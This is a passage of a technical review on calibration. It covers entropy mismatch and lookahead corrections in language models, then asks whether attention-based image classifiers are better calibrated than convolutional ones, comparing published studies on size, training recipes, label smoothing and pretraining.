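| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.13 means that going from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, a factor of 144, roughly halves the error. With an exponent of −0.35, the same increase removes more than 80% of it. At −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take a ten-billion-fold increase in scale.

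Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three kinds of text are too few to establish the link with the power law. The formula also fails for the Wikipedia passages, because a power law with α below 1 cannot be normalized over an unlimited vocabulary. They could not separate the effect of model size from that of changes in the training data, which is public only for Pythia. They suspect that the newer families improve faster because their developers added a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied text.

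In this simplified model, the cause is a shortage of data about rare events rather than a limited model family, so adding parameters without adding data would change nothing. The measurements only partly fit this account. All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, yet the exponent for code in the older families was about −0.2, which suggests that parameters alone can help.

### Why a correction has to look ahead

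Developers usually reduce excess entropy by making improbable tokens less likely, for instance by sampling at a temperature below 1 or only from the most probable tokens. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, lower temperatures reduced the entropy but raised the log loss on human text, so the models covered less of what people write. This is expected from the earlier theory, because a temperature of 1 is already best for next-token log loss. The temperature that removed the mismatch was similar for models of all sizes.

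Instruction tuning generally had the same two effects. In the largest models, it reduced entropy so much that the entropy fell below the log loss. This helps explain how chat models can write long, coherent texts even though their base models accumulate errors.

Braverman and colleagues showed that one kind of temperature scaling avoids the cost. It raises the probability of each complete text to a power and then rescales over all possible texts. This fixes the entropy without increasing the log loss, but the number of possible texts makes it infeasible. Cao and colleagues derive an approximation that works one token at a time. It changes the probability p(v) of each candidate token v to a value proportional to

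p(v)^(1 + α) · e^(−α · H(v)),

where H(v) is the entropy of everything the model would go on to write after v. Here α is the strength of the correction, not the power-law exponent.

Suppose a common token has a probability of 98% and leads to 100 more tokens with 2 nats of entropy each, while a rare token has a probability of 2% and leads to 100 tokens with 3 nats each. With α = 0.02, the correction lowers the rare token's probability to about 0.25%. Without the factor for future entropy, it would fall only to 1.85%. Ordinary temperature scaling treats equally probable tokens alike, whereas this correction lowers a token's probability more when the text after it has higher entropy.

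A calculation in the proof connects this to the argument about unrepresentable corrections. As α increases from zero, with the same value at every position, the log loss on human text initially changes at a rate equal to the log loss minus the entropy. When the entropy exceeds the log loss, a slight correction therefore lowers the loss. So a model with this mismatch either belongs to a family that doesn't contain the correction or was not trained to its family's log-loss optimum.

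Cao and colleagues prove that an accurate predictor of future entropy is enough to build the correction. If the predictor is off by at most δ nats on average, the corrected model's entropy per token differs from its log loss by at most 2δ plus a small term for imperfect fitting, and its log loss is no higher than before. They do not prove that every remedy needs such a predictor. Their procedure is impractical because it fits a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, working backwards from the end of the text.

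It is unknown whether a network could learn to do this internally. Cao and colleagues consider the prediction problem not especially complex, because the output is a single bounded number. But guaranteeing a mismatch below 0.2 nats per token requires a predictor accurate to within 0.1 nats, even though the future entropy of a 1,000-token text can be around 2,000 nats. A less accurate predictor might still remove much of the error in practice.

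Ahmed and Singh developed a usable version that looks only a few tokens ahead. At each step it estimates the entropy of short continuations and adjusts the token probabilities accordingly. Limits on how much the entropy can vary rule out most candidates in advance, so it typically needs about four estimates per generated token instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. When the method looked four tokens ahead, its entropy followed the target closely, with a much smaller mismatch than three common methods that exclude improbable tokens. The improvement comes from extra computation during generation, not from changes to the network's weights. This computation provides information about later tokens that the next-token probabilities alone do not.

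## Why some image architectures are better calibrated

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, so it avoids the errors that build up over long texts, but classifiers of similar accuracy can still differ severalfold in calibration error. In 2017, Guo and colleagues linked poor calibration to larger networks, but by 2021 some of the most accurate classifiers were also among the best calibrated. Several of these did not use convolution, and many researchers credited the architecture for their better calibration. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) still describes vision transformers as inherently better calibrated than convolutional networks. But developers also trained these networks differently, which makes the effect of architecture hard to measure.

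A convolutional network applies small filters across the image, so its early layers combine only nearby pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information across all of them. MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but it combines information across them with fully connected layers rather than convolution or attention.

### Size within 16 families

Most of the evidence that architecture affects calibration comes from *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), which compared 180 models from 16 families. The models were tested mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 10,000 held-out images used to fit temperatures and 40,000 others to measure calibration. ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT, a family of large convolutional ResNets, were all accurate and well calibrated. After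 temperature scaling, ViT and MLP-Mixer were better calibrated than BiT models of the same accuracy.

Within most families, the larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but much more accurate. The larger of two ViTs had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 19.4% and 1.0% for the smaller one. The largest BiT model (937 million parameters) had an error rate 8 points lower than the smallest (26 million) but an ECE 0.9 points higher. The one exception was ResNeXt-WSL, a convolutional family pretrained on billions of social media hashtags, where both accuracy and calibration improved with size.

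The trend reversed on unfamiliar images. Minderer and colleagues tested the models on photographs corrupted by blur, pixelation and other damage at five levels of severity. At high severity, the larger models in most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones, especially after temperature scaling. Calibration also deteriorated more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the other families.

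The small differences on familiar images are near the limit of what the test can measure. Minderer and colleagues sorted the 40,000 predictions into 100 bins of 400. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 0.8 to every image in a bin, its accuracy there will differ from 0.8 by about 0.016 on average, by chance. This chance error adds more to the measured ECE of less accurate models. For BiT, ECE appeared to rise or fall with accuracy depending on the number of bins. The comparisons between families are more reliable because they looked similar with log loss or the Brier score.

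Minderer and colleagues found that changing the size of a BiT model, or the amount of its pretraining, never made it as well calibrated as a ViT of the same accuracy. They therefore speculated that architecture was a major influence on calibration. But BiT and ViT models also differed in other training settings, and these experiments did not rule those out as the cause.

### The same architecture with different training

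*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested 523 public ImageNet classifiers. Before temperature scaling, a group of ViTs were better calibrated than every other kind of model. The best calibrated of them, ViT-T/16, is a small model with an ECE of 0.54%, so a small network need not be badly calibrated. After temperature scaling, these ViTs were still among the best, but the fastest models from another family, HardCoRe-NAS, had the lowest ECE. Other ViTs, trained with different recipes, had no such advantage, so the architecture alone cannot explain the result.

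Across all 523 models, ECE had almost no correlation with the number of parameters, but many families showed a strong correlation in one direction or the other. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and a positive number means that larger models were better calibrated.

| Family | Type | Models | Correlation of size with better calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, successful recipes | Attention | 31 | −0.67 |
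| ViT, other recipes | Attention | 26 | 0.41 |
| XCiT | Attention | 28 | 0.94 |
| XCiT, distilled | Attention | 28 | 0.02 |
| RegNetX | Convolution | 12 | −0.96 |
| NFNet | Convolution | 13 | 0.81 |
| ResNet | Convolution | 33 | 0.03 |

The two ViT rows have opposite signs although the architecture is the same. In XCiT, a strong correlation disappeared when developers trained the models by distillation, in which a network learns from another network's probabilities. Both convolutional and attention families appear at each end of the range.

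Calibration also varies widely among convolutional networks. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023), Tao, Zhu and colleagues evaluated 39,234 convolutional designs, each trained on three datasets. Most designs differed only in the number of filters in each layer, and the others differed in how their layers were connected. On a reduced version of ImageNet, widening every layer from 8 to 64 filters raised the ECE from 3% to 8%. On CIFAR-10, width had only a modest effect, and as total size increased, calibration first worsened and then improved. The networks of different sizes all trained for 90 passes through the data, so the wider ones may have overfitted more.

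A design that was well calibrated on one dataset was often poorly calibrated on another. Calibration rankings on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with those on CIFAR-100 and none with those on the reduced ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the correlation with ImageNet was negative. On CIFAR-10, a network's ECE before temperature scaling barely predicted its ECE afterwards. Much of the original ranking therefore reflected the overall scale of the logits, which any of these networks can change by adjusting its output weights.

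Tao and colleagues also included 11 transformers, but these are hard to compare with the rest because they started from weights already trained on ImageNet, while the convolutional networks were trained from scratch on each dataset.

### Convolution and attention with the same pretraining data

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, 2022) removed one of these differences by comparing 13 models that had all been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet. The models included ConvNeXt, a convolutional family that uses many design choices and training methods from transformers but has no attention.

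The table shows some of the results. The first ECE column is for images cropped and resized the same way for every model, and the second is for images prepared with each model's recommended settings.

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | ECE, common settings | ECE, own settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | Convolution | 25 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| BiT-R101x1 | Convolution | 44 | 5.1% | 1.2% |
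| BiT-R152x4 | Convolution | 936 | 9.4% | 6.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolution | 88 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | Convolution | 348 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention | 86 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | Attention | 304 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Swin-B | Attention | 87 | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| Swin-L | Attention | 195 | 5.5% | 5.7% |

Attention is not enough to ensure good calibration. ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B are almost the same size. ViT-B/16 and Swin-B both use attention, but their calibration differs by 7 points, while ViT-B/16 and the convolutional ConvNeXt-B differ by 1.5. Attention also seems unnecessary, since MLP-Mixer is well calibrated without it.

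Preprocessing the images differently changed the calibration ranking, even though the models' weights stayed the same. ViT-B/16 was the best calibrated of the 13 models when they all used the same preprocessing settings. When each model used its own settings, BiT-R101x1's accuracy rose from 76% to 82%, and it was slightly better calibrated than ViT-B/16.

No architecture was best calibrated on every set of unfamiliar images. Swin-L had an ECE of 6.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them, compared with 7.5% for ConvNeXt-XL and 12.0% for ViT-L/16. BiT's results on this set are hard to interpret because BiT is itself a ResNet.

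Pinto and colleagues matched only the pretraining data and kept each family's usual training recipe, because forcing two architectures to share a recipe can weaken one of them. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) instead aligned the training of a small transformer with that of a ResNet of similar size. With the right recipe, the ResNet became as robust as the transformer to images altered to fool a network, but the transformer kept its advantage on other unfamiliar images. The experiment measured robustness, so it does not settle the question about calibration.

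More recently, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) paired transformers with convolutional networks proposed since 2020. The models in each pair differed by at most one million parameters. The two groups were equally accurate, but the transformers did better on almost every other measure of quality. The study balanced the number of models from each kind of training, but it had less control over some variables here than in its other experiments.

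### Underconfidence in recent models

For years, most reports of miscalibrated image classifiers concerned overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent pretrained models, the convolutional ConvNeXt and the attention-based BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%. An older ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 3.8%.

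A limited model family is unlikely to be the main cause of ConvNeXt's miscalibration. Dividing its logits by a single temperature reduced its ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%, and a network with free output weights would already have made that correction at its log-loss optimum. A shortage of training data is not the obvious explanation either, because it usually makes a network overconfident. Training methods that discourage high confidence are more likely causes.

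Underconfidence can make a model look better calibrated on unfamiliar images. Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence, a gap of 9 points. If its accuracy falls to 75% on harder images and its confidence only to 71%, the gap shrinks to 4 points. Hekler and colleagues saw this pattern on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs. The ECE of the three recent models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the ECE of three older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

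Correcting the underconfidence on familiar images can therefore worsen calibration on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points on images with the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest level.

ConvNeXt's ECE of 9.4% is also far above the 2.9% that Pinto and colleagues measured for a model with the same name, size and type of pretraining. The binning method is unlikely to explain the gap, because Pinto and colleagues got almost the same value with a second method. The accuracies differ slightly too, which suggests that the two groups used different weights or image settings. The gap is larger than many of the reported differences between architectures.

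Calibration results are also mixed for models that match images to text, such as CLIP, which can classify a photograph by measuring how similar it is to each class name. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, and Galil and colleagues found that a version with an added output layer had an ECE of 1.3%, better than 96% of the models they tested. But *Beyond Accuracy* reports that other models of this kind were much worse calibrated than standard classifiers, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) treats the raw predictions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, as underconfident.

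The scale of the similarity scores could explain part of this disagreement. The scores lie between −1 and 1, so applying a softmax directly to them over 1,000 classes would limit the top probability to about 0.7%. Multiplying the scores by a large enough constant removes that limit. Choosing the constant is the same as choosing a temperature, so it has nothing to do with whether the network uses attention.

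### Pretraining data

Minderer and colleagues pretrained BiT models on different numbers of images for the same number of steps and found that the amount of data had no consistent effect on calibration. They also compared public BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, which also differed in training length. After temperature scaling, the smallest model at each dataset size had an ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively.

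Pretraining on ImageNet-21k had mixed effects in other families. Pinto and colleagues report that it lowered ECE from 3.9% to 2.3% for ConvNeXt-L but raised it from 5.1% to 8.5% for Swin-B. On ImageNet-A, it lowered ECE in both families, from 22.6% to 8.3% for ConvNeXt-B and from 20.4% to 8.6% for Swin-B, so pretraining seems to matter much more for unfamiliar images. Comparing a pretrained transformer with a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet confounds the benefit of pretraining with the effect of architecture.

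### Label smoothing, augmentation and distillation

Label smoothing changes the target of training. Instead of assigning probability 1 to the correct class, the target moves a small share ε to a uniform distribution over all K classes. If the true probability of a class is p, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is then

q = (1 − ε)p + ε/K.

With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, a classifier at the population optimum of this loss would be underconfident by about 0.1 times its accuracy, or 8.6 points at 86.2% accuracy. That is close to the 9.4% that Hekler and colleagues measured for ConvNeXt, but it does not prove that smoothing was the cause. Galil and colleagues list the same amount of smoothing for some of the best-calibrated ViTs, where overconfidence from limited data may have cancelled much of the effect.

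Minderer and colleagues isolated the effect of label smoothing by training a convolutional network, EfficientNet-B4, with different amounts of it. Before temperature scaling, the networks trained with some smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how corrupted the test images were. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption.

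One possible reason is that a single temperature cannot exactly undo label smoothing. With two classes and ε = 0.1, smoothing changes a true probability of 0.8 to 0.77, and recovering it requires multiplying the logit by 1.15. A true probability of 0.99 becomes 0.941, which requires a factor of 1.66. Smoothing can therefore bend the calibration curve in a way that could be mistaken for the effect of a limited model family.

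A comparison of architectures is easier to interpret if neither network uses smoothing. For such a comparison, *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) retrains two classifiers of gastrointestinal disease images, a ResNet and a ViT, without smoothing and with every other setting unchanged.

Data augmentation, which alters the training images, can have a similar effect when it also alters the labels. CutMix, for example, pastes part of one photograph into another and splits the label between their classes. A network trained this way may remain too cautious about ordinary photographs. Galil and colleagues compared seven ViT training recipes and concluded that advanced augmentation was unlikely to explain why three of them worked so well, since two of those three did not use it. The only remaining possible explanation they named was batch size, the number of images processed in each training step, which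 was 4,096 in those three recipes and at most 2,048 in the others.

The successful and unsuccessful recipes also differed consistently in settings other than batch size. All three successful recipes used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and none used CutMix. All four unsuccessful recipes used CutMix and no dropout. Warmup, the initial phase when training steps gradually get larger, lasted 3.4 epochs in the successful recipes and at least 5 in the others. Because all these settings changed together with batch size, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered, and it does not rule out that CutMix harmed the unsuccessful models.

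The evidence for distillation is stronger. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that had the same architecture and differed only in how they were trained. Distillation improved ECE more than any other training method they examined, and it often helped even when the network that supplied the probabilities was much worse calibrated than its student. The reason is still unknown.

### Training length

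None of these comparisons isolates early stopping across architectures, which would require stopping each network at its lowest log loss on held-out images and keeping the objective and data as similar as possible. Most of the comparisons used finished public models, whose developers had chosen different training lengths.

The closest experiment varied BiT's pretraining length while keeping the data fixed. Longer pretraining of one large model reduced its error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. Each network completed a full training schedule, so this measures the effect of training longer rather than of stopping a run early.

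Architecture could still affect calibration through overfitting, which was the main source of calibration error on new images in experiments by Carrell and colleagues. An architecture that generalizes better from a limited sample may therefore be better calibrated on new images, even if it has no additional way to correct its own outputs.

This may help explain the medical results of Hekler and colleagues. They fine-tuned two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (ViT and BEiT) on four sets of medical images, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound scans to 109,309 retinal scans. The convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated on all four. They suggest that convolution suits the local patterns in such images, but they did not test this explanation separately from the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

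### What attention can represent

No experiment in these studies shows that attention lets a network represent a recalibration that convolution cannot. There is also no obvious reason to expect this when the recalibration depends only on the logit, because in either kind of network the output layer can shift and rescale the logit, and a few ordinary hidden units can transform it nonlinearly.

Attention might make it easier for a network to adjust its confidence for each image, for example by lowering it when distant parts of a photograph suggest different classes. But a convolutional network can also combine information from distant parts in its later layers, and none of the comparisons measured such adjustments.

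The results with flexible recalibration maps do not favour attention either. On ImageNet photographs like those in the training data, Hekler and colleagues found that isotonic regression and splines (smooth curves) reduced calibration error more than temperature scaling did for all six models tested, four of which use attention. Swin, one of those four, gained little from temperature scaling. Attention therefore did not remove the need for a more flexible correction than temperature scaling in these trained networks, although label smoothing or other parts of the training could have created that need.

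To test this directly, researchers could train a convolutional network and an attention network of similar size with plain log loss, using enough images that neither overfits. They would then fit the same recalibration maps to both on held-out images. If a map lowered the loss only for the convolutional network, they could add units to that network to compute the map, then retrain it. A lasting improvement in both log loss and calibration would suggest that the original network lacked that correction, provided that adding the same number of units elsewhere helped less.
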